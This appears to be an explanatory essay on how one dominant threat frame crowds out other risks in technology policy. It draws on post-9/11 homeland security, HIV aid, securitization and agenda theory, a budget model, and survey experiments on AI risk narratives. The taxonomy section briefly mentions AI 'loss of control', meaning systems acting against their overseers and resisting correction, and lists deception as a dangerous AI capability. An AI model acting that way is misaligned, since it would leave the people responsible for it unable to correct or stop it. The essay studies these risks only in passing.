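# How a dominant threat frame crowds out other risks in technology policy

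## What crowding out means and how it could be shown

Governments divide limited money, staff and time among many dangers. When one danger comes to define a field of policy, it can crowd out others, which then get less money, staff, attention or legal effort than they would have if the government had not given it priority. Critics have argued that this happened in American biodefense after the anthrax letters of 2001 and in cyber policy. They now argue that it is happening with artificial intelligence, which many politicians in Washington treat chiefly as a race with China.

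The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) faced this charge early. Congress created it after the attacks of September 11, 2001, mainly to prevent another, but the department also absorbed the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), and with it the federal response to hurricanes, floods and earthquakes. By 2005 DHS based its planning on 15 emergency scenarios, 12 of them terrorist attacks, according to *Homeland Security* (2005), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal agencies for Congress. Nearly three of every four dollars in that year's DHS grants for first responders went to programs against terrorism. Terry Ebbert, the homeland security director of New Orleans, asked to buy cheap flat-bottomed aluminum boats so that police and firefighters could rescue people from floods. Officials refused, and Ebbert blamed grant rules that tied nearly all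 spending to weapons of mass destruction. His account appears in *A Failure of Initiative*, the House of Representatives' report on Hurricane Katrina, which flooded the city in August 2005.

The boats are a memorable but inconclusive example. GAO judged that 30 of the 36 capabilities DHS wanted first responders to have would be useful in natural disasters as well as attacks. DHS officials told the House investigators that the 2004 grants had paid for more than $1 billion of equipment with both uses, mostly radios that let different services talk to each other. Such dual-purpose spending is justified by one threat but also reduces another. It is much easier to establish whether New Orleans got its boats than whether the campaign against terrorism left the city less prepared for a flood than it would otherwise have been.

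### Threat frames

A threat frame is a shared account of what the main danger is, who or what causes it, and what kind of response fits. The idea comes from communication research. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) defined framing as selecting some aspects of a subject and making them more salient, usually to promote a definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgment and a remedy. His example was the "cold war" frame in American news, which presented a foreign civil war as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral wrong, and American support for the other side as the remedy.

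Entman's points about omissions matter more for crowding out than the rest of his argument. He observed that before the 1991 Gulf War, American elites debated whether to attack Iraq soon or give sanctions more time, but tacitly agreed not to argue for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. Journalists therefore did not treat negotiation as news, it won few supporters, and no politician felt pressure to take it up.

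In the state-competition frame, the main danger of a technology is that a rival state gets ahead in it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a House Republican who told a hearing that "we are in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence", and describes both parties as agreeing that AI policy must keep China from dominating the field. Republicans warn against regulating too much, while Democrats defend safety rules within the same frame by arguing that well-designed guardrails would help American innovation.

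Some critics think the frame is wrong. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an argument that the race story is in large part a Western fiction, that several of its promoters profit from it, and that the real race is between mostly American companies. That dispute is separate from the one about crowding out, since an accurate frame can still take resources from other work, and a false one may affect only what people say.

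### What a risk can lose

American emergency management after 2001 supplies examples of all four losses. The first was attention. Alabama held or joined about 50 training exercises a year, and *A Failure of Initiative* reports that state officials said federal funding rules required them to build almost every one around a terrorist threat. Grants to local fire departments also fell, from $750 million in fiscal year 2004 to $715 million in 2005, and the administration proposed $500 million for 2006. FEMA lost staff, including some of its top disaster specialists and senior leaders. As for legal authority, a 2002 statute assigned FEMA to merge the federal government's emergency plans into one, but DHS gave the work to the Transportation Security Administration. These losses can occur separately. For example, an agency can keep its budget but lose its mandate, or keep both while no senior official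 reads its warnings.

Displacement is crowding out in which the other risk gets less than it had before. The firefighter grants fit that description if the priority on terrorism caused the cut. With dilution, the other risk keeps what it had but its share of the total falls. Most of GAO's figures for 2001 to 2005 look like dilution. Funding rose substantially across the grant programs, but grants for all-hazards planning, which prepares capacities useful in many kinds of emergency, rose more slowly, while the grant program for high-threat cities grew from about $21 million to $885 million.

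Health economists make the same distinction. *Has HIV/AIDS displaced other health funding priorities?* (Lordan, Tang and Carmignani, 2011) separates "dollar displacement" from "share displacement" and relies only on the first. Shares must add up to 100 percent, so when one program's share rises, another's must fall, even if no program has lost money. This reasoning is sound, but dollar amounts can also mislead, because a program with a flat budget falls behind if its costs rise or the danger it addresses grows.

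### Safety, security and the pull of "national security"

In engineering, safety is protection against harm from faults and side effects, while security is protection against harm from adversaries. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, so the recipient can detect accidental corruption. The checksum is useless against an intelligent enemy, who can alter the message and compute a new checksum, so the sender then needs a code that depends on a secret key. Similarly, a self-driving car may handle ordinary roads well but be open to hackers, while a medical system may guard its data well but give biased advice. A security failure can also cause a safety failure, since a hacker who takes over the car can crash it.

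Older industries have kept safety and security apart. Qi and colleagues note in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) that diplomats negotiated nuclear safety and nuclear security separately. The border is less settled in AI. According to Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025), experts agree on what AI security means, but some use "safety" only for whether a system works reliably, while others also include deepfakes and biased decisions.

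Choosing between the words "safety" and "security" can change what an institution works on. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, the Center for AI Policy objected in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) that attending only to misuse was like worrying about who the pilot is and ignoring the safety of the airplane. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) tests the safety frameworks that leading AI developers publish against the definition of safety in the international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51. The standard defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, and risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The paper concludes that, by this definition, the frameworks look far more like security.

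Calling an issue "national security" is a claim about its rank. In Washington, an issue with that label has a council in the White House, committees in Congress and a possible route into the defense budget. Drezner (2024) explains in *How Everything Became National Security and National Security Became Everything* that advocates of all kinds want the label for their cause because they hope for more attention and resources. Disaster policy shows that the label can bring money. According to *The Red Pill*, an SSRC essay on Katrina, disasters had always ranked very low on local, state and federal agendas, and "serious money" arrived only with terrorism.

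The term "national security" has not always had this force. The historian Andrew Preston counted four public uses of it by sitting presidents between 1918 and 1931, according to Bunk's *the strange career of national security*. The list of national security issues has grown since then, and Drezner says that officials add new issues and seldom remove old ones. He concludes that if everything is national security, the label no longer ranks anything, and the more likely failure is that Washington tries to handle too many issues at once. This conflicts with the simplest account of crowding out.

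### Three groups of AI risk

AI risks fall roughly into three groups. The first is misuse, where people deliberately use AI to cause harm, for instance through fraud, cyberattacks or the development of biological weapons. The second is loss of control, where AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, and those people cannot readily stop or correct them. The third is harm to people and institutions from ordinary use, where nobody intends harm and the AI remains under control. Examples include biased loan decisions, wrong medical advice, lost jobs and a habit of trusting AI's answers.

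This sorting adapts the one in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The report puts unreliable output under malfunctions, next to loss of control. This sorting puts it under ordinary use instead, because a chatbot's bad medical advice and a system that nobody can shut down call for different agencies and remedies. Any sorting will have overlaps, however. A survey of 272 experts, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), used a category called "dangerous capabilities". These capabilities include deception and weapons design, and they could lead to harm through misuse, misaligned goals or accident.

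Security language fits misuse best because misuse has a perpetrator. It fits loss of control awkwardly and most harms from ordinary use hardly at all. If a security frame crowds out other AI risks, ordinary-use harms should be among the first to lose attention. But a risk can drop off a list for other reasons. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy, environmental impact and copyright, and the 2026 edition left them out. Bengio and colleagues explain that they narrowed the scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement other efforts such as a United Nations scientific panel. Readers can't tell from a table of contents alone whether a topic was crowded out or sensibly left to others.

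### The missing comparison

A risk near the bottom of the list is neglected only if it gets less effort than its likely harm and the usefulness of further work would justify. On likely harm, Saeri and colleagues cite the international risk-management standard ISO 31000 for the principle that risks should be ranked by impact weighted by likelihood and given effort in proportion to expected harm. The usefulness of further work also matters, because the next million dollars may be better spent elsewhere than on a grave danger that nobody knows how to reduce.

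Their own survey, conducted in late 2025, suggests that few AI risks can safely be ignored. If governments and companies took no new measures, the experts on average gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. One of the two highest severity scores went to "competitive dynamics", the danger that companies or states racing each other release unsafe systems, whereas the state-competition frame treats losing the race as the danger. These figures are expert judgments, not measured frequencies, and the headlines everyone sees may have influenced them. The survey also did not measure how much effort each risk already receives, so it cannot by itself show which risks are neglected.

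The second problem is that, even when a risk has clearly lost ground, we have to estimate what would have happened without the dominant frame. Suppose a flood program has $100 million before a terrorist attack and $110 million after it, while counterterrorism spending goes from $50 million to $500 million. The flood program's share of the combined spending has dropped from two-thirds to less than a fifth. If its budget would have reached $130 million without the attack, the new priority has cost it $20 million, although its budget never fell. If its budget would have stayed at $100 million, it has gained $10 million. The recorded budgets are the same in both cases, so they can't show which one occurred.

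Researchers on foreign aid have argued over this problem for years. Jeremy Shiffman, a scholar of global health policy, found in donor records that AIDS rose from about 5 percent of health aid in 1992–93 to about 30 percent in 2003–05, while total health aid grew from $2.7 billion to $11.1 billion. All other health aid therefore roughly tripled, even as its share fell from about 95 percent to 70 percent. Of the other categories he examined, only family planning shrank in real terms. A commentary from the Center for Global Development pointed out that such records could not show what would have happened without AIDS. Other health aid might have absorbed the money and grown faster, or it might have grown more slowly, because the drama of the epidemic drew donors to global health in the first place.

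Some individual allocations are still hard to defend. *'Show me the money'*, a study of American health aid from 1995 to 2019, reports that Rwanda received $47 million for HIV, which about 3 percent of its people had, and $18 million for malaria, then its leading cause of illness and death. A Rwandan government report called the result a gross misallocation. This is good evidence that malaria was neglected but weaker evidence that HIV crowded it out, since the donors might never have offered the $47 million for malaria.

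One way to approach the counterfactual is to compare many cases. Lordan and colleagues tracked aid to each country from year to year, adjusting for national income and worldwide trends. When HIV aid to a country rose by 1 percent, aid for its general health system fell by 0.09 percent. At that rate, a doubling of HIV aid would accompany a cut of about 6 percent. They also found that HIV aid displaced malaria funding after a year's delay, but they found no displacement of tuberculosis funding. Tuberculosis often strikes people with HIV, and donors seem to have treated the two diseases as part of the same problem. The effects disappeared in countries with little HIV. The method cannot rule out that some change within a country affected both kinds of aid, but it is a much more direct test of crowding out than a falling share.

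Money is also only an input. Grépin (2012), in *HIV donor funding has both boosted and curbed...*, studied the non-HIV health services that people in sub-Saharan Africa received between 2003 and 2010 and found gains in some and losses in others.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can supply mechanisms, such as a fixed budget or a minister with too little time, and the conditions under which they should operate, but not the size of the effect. Experiments can establish cause on a small scale. In a well-known experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Entman describes, 72 percent of subjects chose a disease program when told it would save 200 of 600 people, but only 22 percent chose the identical program when told that 400 would die. The wording alone caused the difference, though the subjects were not running an agency or answering to a legislature.

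Sudden staff moves and budgets provide evidence closer to government. If an agency moves people to a new priority, researchers can track what happens to the work those people left, provided the emergency behind the move did not also change that work. Budgets record real sums, but people choose the categories. *How HIV/AIDS scale-up has impacted on non-HIV priority services in Zambia* cites two tallies of HIV's share of world health aid in 2007, one of 23 percent and the other of 47 percent. Spending that serves two purposes is even harder to categorize.

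Surveys and audits can collect the views of the people who do the work. Of 39 first responder departments that answered GAO's question about DHS training, exercises and grants, 31 disagreed that these were focused on all hazards. GAO did not choose the departments at random and warned against generalizing from their answers. Such answers may also be biased, because people whose programs are losing support have a reason to complain.

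Documents and speeches show stated priorities, which may differ from the real ones. In two 2003 directives, the president told DHS to prepare for all hazards, but two years later about three-quarters of its first-responder grant money was still going to counterterrorism programs. Officials can also talk a great deal about one threat while moving little money, so a speech about China is not by itself evidence that any other program lost funding.

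## Theories of why one threat displaces others, and why it might not

A theory of crowding out has to explain both why one threat gains prominence and why others lose attention or resources as a result. The best-known theories in security studies deal mainly with the first question. The answer to the second depends on whether the threats compete for something scarce, such as a minister's time or a fixed budget, and economists and scholars of bureaucracy have written more about that.

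### How an issue becomes a security threat

Securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures. Ole Wæver, a scholar of international relations in Copenhagen, developed the idea around the end of the Cold War, when many in his field wanted "security" to cover welfare, migration and the environment as well as military matters. Wæver argued in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) that an official who calls something a security issue is performing an act, like making a bet or naming a ship. The official puts the issue in a special category and claims the right to use whatever means are necessary to block the threat.

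Wæver argued that security problems take priority because they threaten the survival of the state as a sovereign unit. A government that loses its sovereignty can no longer set policy on other matters, such as schools, so it must deal with that threat first. He took the idea from Clausewitz's account of war, in which each side in a test of survival has grounds to commit all its forces, and he thought it could spread to contests fought without armies. He also warned that people in power could easily use this reasoning for their own ends.

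Wæver, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde built this into a full theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Baele and Thomson describe the sequence in *Securitization Theory*. A speaker, who may be a politician, an agency or a lobbyist, declares that an issue threatens the existence of something people value, such as the state or a civilization, and that the danger calls for urgent measures outside the normal rules. An audience then accepts or rejects both the threat and the measures. If it accepts them, the issue leaves ordinary political bargaining, and officials can do things they could not have justified before. A speaker with authority and a favorable setting has a better chance of success, but attempts can fail.

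None of this shows that other risks get less attention or money. The main concern in the 1998 book was that emergency treatment leaves less room to contest policy on the securitized issue itself. A government can suspend legal protections for terrorism suspects without cutting funds for flood control. Wæver's argument about survival explains why officials might feel entitled to divert those funds, but whether they do depends on how budgets and staffing work.

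Floyd's *Extraordinary or ordinary measures* offers a test of successful securitization that better suits research on crowding out. It drops the requirements that an audience approve and that the threat be existential. Under this test, securitization succeeds when someone identifies a threat, a relevant official changes what the government does, and the official justifies the change by pointing to that threat. A speech would not count unless it led to such a change, for example a transfer of inspectors.

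The theory is weak at predicting which threats will catch on. A critic writing for Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics, points out that George W. Bush successfully presented the September 11 attacks as a war on American values, whereas Franklin Roosevelt, a more gifted orator, struggled to convince a skeptical public that Germany was an imminent threat. McDonald (2024), in *Emergency measures?*, starts from the similar puzzle that terrorism won a prominent place on Western security agendas although climate change is clearly the more fundamental threat to life. Something besides words must matter, perhaps a visible enemy or a shocking event. But a shocking event can change budgets directly, however politicians frame it, which complicates any test of the theory.

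### National threats and threats to everyone

A frame can also crowd out a different account of the same danger. Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritization and Security Constellations*, considered threats to something larger than a state, such as humanity. They argued that states easily cast one another as threats, but that people who speak for the whole world have trouble finding an audience.

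Nathan Sears, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, argued in *Existential security* (2020) that a national security frame could worsen threats to human survival. In his doctoral thesis, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*, he then examined why states so often fail to act on such threats. He found that the view that a technology or process endangers humanity and requires mutual restraint competes with the view that a rival endangers the nation and requires strength. He concluded that when the national view prevails among the great powers, they do too little about the common danger.

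Sears's clearest case is the control of atomic energy. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under an international authority. The Soviet Union would not stop working on a bomb while the Americans kept theirs, and each government came to see falling behind as the greater danger. His other nine cases are nuclear proliferation, nuclear winter (the cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause), the campaign to prohibit nuclear weapons, biological weapons, the ozone hole, global warming, the "climate emergency", biodiversity loss and AI. States did respond to some of these dangers, agreeing to ban biological weapons and to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

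The pattern is suggestive, but Sears chose the cases and classified the outcomes himself. Four of the ten concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate, so they are not ten independent tests. Sears records partial successes on proliferation and nuclear winter, whereas Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, hold that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons has succeeded. Sears also counts an attempt as a failure if states do not respond strongly enough to reduce the danger, and states that are busy competing almost by definition do not respond that way. Finally, hostility between great powers could cause both the national frame and the weak response, with the frame itself having little effect.

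*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears but gives more weight to timing. When scientists invented the atomic bomb, leaders disagreed about whether it threatened humanity. According to the author's summary, Harry Truman was only half persuaded of the case for international control, and Joseph Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognized the danger, governments had built their defenses around the weapon. People alive now also get most of the benefits of deterrence, while later generations bear much of the risk. Such short time horizons would weaken the response to a shared danger even without a rival.

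Lewis-Jones goes further in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, arguing that efforts to protect humanity succeed only when states see them as serving their own national security. If he is right, framing a shared threat as a national one is sometimes the only way to get it addressed. Sears's evidence on AI predates most of the policy contest that later securitization studies examine, because he defended his thesis in October 2022 (Lecavalier 2023), a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

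### Alarm that feeds on itself

A threat can gain prominence without an authoritative speaker promoting it. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how this happens. They began with the availability heuristic, psychologists' finding that people judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. After a vivid event, news coverage makes examples easy to recall. People who know little about the risk then take other people's alarm as evidence of danger. Some doubters keep quiet to avoid looking callous or ignorant. Public discussion becomes more one-sided, which makes the danger seem more plausible and brings more coverage.

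Kuran and Sunstein called activists who set off or steer such a process "availability entrepreneurs". One of their cases was TWA Flight 800, which exploded off Long Island in July 1996. Many people immediately suspected a bomb or a missile, and the government tightened airport security within days. Investigators eventually concluded that vapor in a fuel tank had exploded. The security measures may have been worth having anyway, but people had been alarmed about the wrong cause.

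Cascades can form without dishonesty, but some people gain from them. Agencies can ask for larger budgets and wider powers, contractors have something to sell, and experts and news organizations find an audience. Elected officials also have an incentive to act on warnings, because voters punish leaders who ignored a warning before an attack but rarely those who overspent preparing for one that never came. The political scientists Trevor Thrall and Jane Cramer define "threat inflation" as attempts by elites to create more concern about a threat than a disinterested analysis would justify. Critics have alleged threat inflation in cyber policy and other fields.

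A warning can be true even if someone gains from it. Companies that make flood barriers profit from fear of floods, but the risk of flooding is real in some towns. To show that a threat has been exaggerated, a critic needs an analysis by people with no stake in the result, and for rare or new dangers that analysis often does not exist.

### Room on the agenda

Political scientists who study government agendas explain more directly why other issues lose. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) that a government can handle many issues at once because specialists in agencies, committees and interest groups each look after their own, but presidents and party leaders can attend to only a few at a time. Policy therefore tends to stay the same for years and then change quickly when an issue reaches these leaders, often with a new public image.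 This happened to American nuclear power when its image shifted from cheap energy to danger, and its opponents found courts, state regulators and new congressional committees willing to hear them.

On this account, a dominant threat frame keeps top leaders from turning to other issues. Specialists on those issues keep working and may keep their budgets, but they cannot easily get a new law, a reorganization or a large increase in funds, all of which need leaders' attention. This might hardly affect a program for a stable risk. It would do much more harm to work on a danger that is growing or changing, and that harm would not show up as a budget cut.

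*Party Mandates and the Politics of Attention* (Froio, Bevan and Jennings) describes how parties in office must divide scarce attention between their election promises and new public concerns. Some subjects are hard for any government to put aside. *Effects of the Core Functions of Government on the Diversity of Executive Agendas* (Jennings, Bevan and colleagues, 2011) names five: defense, international affairs, the economy, the running of government, and the rule of law. The study compared the agendas of executives in several European countries and the United States over the postwar decades, and found that more attention to any of the first four went with a narrower range of issues overall.

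A common measure of an agenda's diversity is Shannon entropy, −Σ p·ln p, where p is each issue's share of attention. Five issues with equal shares give 1.61. If one issue has 60 percent and the others have 10 percent each, entropy drops to 1.23, equivalent to about 3.4 equal issues. Some of this drop is the arithmetic of shares, so the finding of Jennings and colleagues is better evidence of dilution than of displacement. The finding does suggest why the state-competition frame could be unusually powerful. That frame ties a technology to defense, foreign affairs and the economy, three subjects that leaders already put first.

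### Agencies with several goals

In the agencies, the scarce resource is effort. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). Suppose an employee divides time between two tasks and finds an hour of either equally tiring. The employer can measure results on both and pays a bonus of *a* for an hour's worth of results on the first task and *b* on the second. If *a* is larger than *b*, a worker who cares only about pay and fatigue spends every hour on the first task. If the employer cannot measure the second task, *b* is zero, and raising *a* means the worker gives up more pay for each hour spent on the second. Their example was teachers, who may neglect curiosity and creative thinking if their pay depends on test scores. An employer who values both tasks may do better to pay a flat wage.

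Agency staff seldom earn bonuses, but they answer to legislators, presidents and the press. In *Too Many Things to Do* (2009), the law professor Eric Biber applied the model to agencies. He argued that an agency with several goals will tend to fall short on those that are hard to measure and that conflict with easily measured ones. The US Forest Service, for example, had to produce timber and also protect wildlife and recreation. Timber was easy to count in board feet, but the condition of a forest's wildlife was much harder to report to Congress.

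A dominant threat frame changes which goal outsiders watch, even if that goal is hard to measure. Nobody can easily count the terrorist attacks an agency has prevented, so its overseers count exercises, plans and equipment instead. Alabama officials described this kind of pressure when they explained why nearly all their exercises involved terrorism.

In the model, effort on one goal takes effort away from another only if the two compete. When work on one makes the other easier, a stronger reward for the first can increase effort on both. For example, an agency rewarded for buying shared radios to prepare for one danger ends up better prepared for others.

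### How a strong frame could help other risks

The opposing theory is that a dominant threat frame could leave every risk with more money than it would otherwise have had, even if one risk takes most of the increase. Legislatures also raise total spending when they are frightened, and American emergency grants and world health aid both grew as one threat became the top priority. Crowding out is easiest to imagine when a legislature fixes the total before dividing it.

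Some spending protects against more than one threat. Suppose a dollar spent on one threat does half as much good against a second as a dollar meant for the second. Moving a dollar from the second threat to the first then reduces protection against the second by only 50 cents' worth. A strong frame can also help officials justify work on other risks. A health department may find it easier to hire epidemiologists for bioterrorism than for influenza, and then use them for both. Legislators may likewise find it easier to defend AI safety rules as a way to stay ahead of China.

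Each of these benefits has a limit. If the new money comes from taxes or from programs outside the field, a study of that field alone won't measure the cost. Ring-fenced funding, which can be spent only on a stated purpose, can prevent officials from using the new staff or equipment for anything else. The frame provides cover only for measures that fit it. A rule that protects AI models from foreign thieves easily fits the contest with China, but a rule that delays an American company's release to allow more testing may seem to help China.

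### Two risks and one budget

A simple model shows why it matters whether the budget can grow. Suppose two risks are equally dangerous, and spending *x* units on either leaves an expected loss of 100·exp(−*x*/10) from it. With no spending, the loss is 100. Every 10 units cut the remaining loss to about 37 percent of its previous level, so each unit reduces the loss by less than the one before. If the government has 40 units, an even split leaves a loss of 13.5 from each risk, or 27.1 in all, which is the lowest possible total.

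Now suppose a threat frame leads the government to weigh losses from one risk *m* times too heavily. Call spending on that risk *x*₁ and spending on the other *x*₂, and write *s* for the scale, here 10, which sets how slowly returns diminish. The government keeps moving money toward the favored risk until the last unit seems to do equal good on either side:

*m*·exp(−*x*₁/*s*) = exp(−*x*₂/*s*)

Taking logarithms gives *x*₁ − *x*₂ = *s*·ln *m*. Because the total is fixed, the favored risk gets (*s*/2)·ln *m* more than it would under an even split, and the other gets that much less. With fourfold overweighting, this shift is 5 × 1.386, or 6.9 units, so the split becomes 26.9 and 13.1. The loss from the favored risk halves and the loss from the other doubles, which raises the total loss by a quarter, to 33.8.

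Because the shift grows with the logarithm of the exaggeration, overweighting a risk sixteenfold moves only twice as much money as overweighting it fourfold. The shift is the same for any budget, so it takes a larger share of a small one. With fourfold overweighting, the other risk would get nothing if the budget were 13.9 units or less.

At the opposite extreme, the government can buy as many units as it likes at a fixed price. Suppose that at this price it would buy 20 units for each risk without the frame. If the frame makes it overweight one risk fourfold, it buys *s*·ln *m*, or 13.9, more units for that risk and has no reason to change the 20 it buys for the other.

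| Case | Favored risk | Other risk | Total spending | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 20.0 | 20.0 | 40.0 | 27.1 |
| Fixed budget, fourfold overweighting | 26.9 | 13.1 | 40.0 | 33.8 |
| New money for the favored risk only | 33.9 | 20.0 | 53.9 | 16.9 |
| The larger budget, split evenly | 26.9 | 26.9 | 53.9 | 13.5 |

Under the fixed budget, the other risk is displaced because it loses 6.9 units of its earlier funding. With new money it keeps all of that funding, although its share of spending falls from 50 percent to 37, and the public's total loss is smaller than at the start. A critic can still object that an even split of the larger budget would have reduced that loss to 13.5. But failing to make the best use of new money amounts to crowding out only if the government would have found the 13.9 units without the frame and split them evenly. In that case, the other risk receives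 6.9 units less than it would have without the frame.

The new money may also not be worth spending. At the price that made 20 units the right amount to spend, the extra 13.9 units cost the equivalent of 18.8 units of loss but prevent only 10.2. If the favored risk really is four times as dangerous, the weighting is correct and the uneven split is the best use of a fixed budget.

Most real budgets probably fall between the two extremes. Suppose the frame brings in 4.5 new units and also tilts the whole budget as before. The favored risk gets 29.2 units and the other gets 15.3, and the total loss is 27.1, the same as under the original even split. If the frame brings in between 4.5 and 13.9 new units, the total loss falls below 27.1 even though the other risk gets less money than before.

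## Experiments and surveys: does concern about one threat reduce concern about others?

The psychologist Elke Weber has argued that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that when they become more worried about one threat, they worry less about others. If she is right, the state-competition frame could weaken public demand for action on other AI risks even before officials shifted any funding. *Unveiling the global nexus* describes a rival hypothesis, "affect generalization", which holds that rising fear of one threat can increase concern about another.

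### The pandemic as a test

Studies by Weber and by Lorraine Whitmarsh during the 2008 recession gave early support to the finite pool of worry hypothesis, finding that economic trouble displaced concern about climate change. The COVID-19 pandemic allowed a sharper test because it caused enormous new worry within weeks, and that worry did not depend on people's earlier views on the climate.

For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed 2,777 UK residents in April 2019 and 1,858 of them again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. Respondents rated how serious climate change was in four respects and how far they agreed with five statements about whether it is real and whether humans cause it. Because the same people answered twice, a change could not come merely from drawing a different sample.

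Three of the four seriousness ratings did not change significantly. The fourth, seriousness "for you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale, less than a tenth of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.09). On four of the five statements, respondents had become slightly more convinced that climate change is real and man-made, though these changes were even smaller. Asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55 percent of respondents chose climate change and 33 percent chose COVID-19. For the UK, they chose the two in almost equal numbers.

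Attention to climate change did fall. Evensen and colleagues also counted words in about 124 million tweets sent from the UK. "Climate" appeared in 0.145 percent of them in the year before the pandemic and in 0.064 percent from March to August 2020, a drop of 56 percent. Extra tweets about the virus may explain some of this drop, but they could explain all of it only if they had more than doubled the total number of tweets.

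American Facebook users showed the same pattern. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) examined all the links these users shared from August 2019 to December 2020. Sharing of climate content fell by 80 percent as COVID-19 spread in the spring of 2020. It recovered briefly in the autumn, during record wildfires and droughts, and then fell again.

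Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, measured both attention and worry in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to COVID-19 and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it. Worry about one threat was positively associated with worry about the other, and the belief that the two problems are connected did not fully explain this association. Sisco and colleagues concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention, but evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited.

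The difference may lie partly in how researchers measure attention and worry. Sharing an article takes time, and it competes with everything else a person might share that day. A survey question about climate change reminds people of the subject, so someone who hasn't thought about it for a month can still sincerely call it grave, yet may never mention it to friends or a member of Congress. If leaders can attend to only a few issues, as agenda theorists argue, a loss of public attention could do damage even while worry holds steady.

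Some evidence conflicts with this pattern. Researchers who analyzed tweets from 2019 through 2021 found fewer about climate change when COVID-19 cases and deaths were higher, even though Twitter had more daily users in 2020 and 2021. The remaining climate tweets also expressed less fear and anger, which the researchers took as support for a finite pool of worry. That inference is doubtful because the most anxious users may have switched to tweeting about the virus, leaving calmer people to tweet about climate. The average tone would then change without anyone worrying less.

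The survey by Evensen and colleagues is weak in a different way, because it measured whether people thought climate change was real and serious, not how anxious they felt about it. Evensen and colleagues called for further studies using more emotional measures. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health and sleep, calls the evidence for a finite pool of worry mixed and cites a finding that worry about the climate falls during armed conflicts.

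Climate change may also be an unusually durable worry. Evensen and colleagues suggest that it became a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry in the decade after the recession studies. A danger that most people have only just heard of might be easier to displace. The period spanned by Evensen and colleagues' two surveys also included school strikes, Australian wildfires and a new British climate law, which could have raised concern and hidden a fall. The researchers found no significant link between having heard of such events and a change in how severe people thought climate change was, but they could not rule out that the events had hidden a fall in concern.

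Some evidence suggests that fear of one threat can increase concern about another. In *The Effect of Coronavirus Exposure on CEO Perceptions of Climate Change*, Chinese executives agreed fairly strongly that climate change is as serious a global crisis as COVID-19 (an average of 3.97 on a five-point scale), and less strongly that environmental damage had caused the outbreak (3.24). The study concludes that fear of another global crisis changed the executives' views on climate more than any perceived link between the two problems did. Agreement with two statements is weak evidence about motives, but the result is consistent with Sisco and colleagues' findings.

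### Extinction warnings and present-day harms of AI

AI researchers have had a similar dispute. Critics say that talk of AI destroying humanity distracts people from biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans for the first experiment, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. The samples came from Prolific, a paid survey platform, and were balanced for ideology and gender but not random samples of either country.

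Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to human existence, its present harms or its benefits. The control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

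The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction hypothesis were correct, ratings of present-day harms should have fallen at the same time.

| Rating of present-day harms | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
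| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven estimates are positive, though only one is statistically significant. The exception is the second study's drop of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of present-day harms, with a P value just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. The P values are adjusted for the 69 hypotheses tested across the three studies, since that many tests will produce some striking results by chance.

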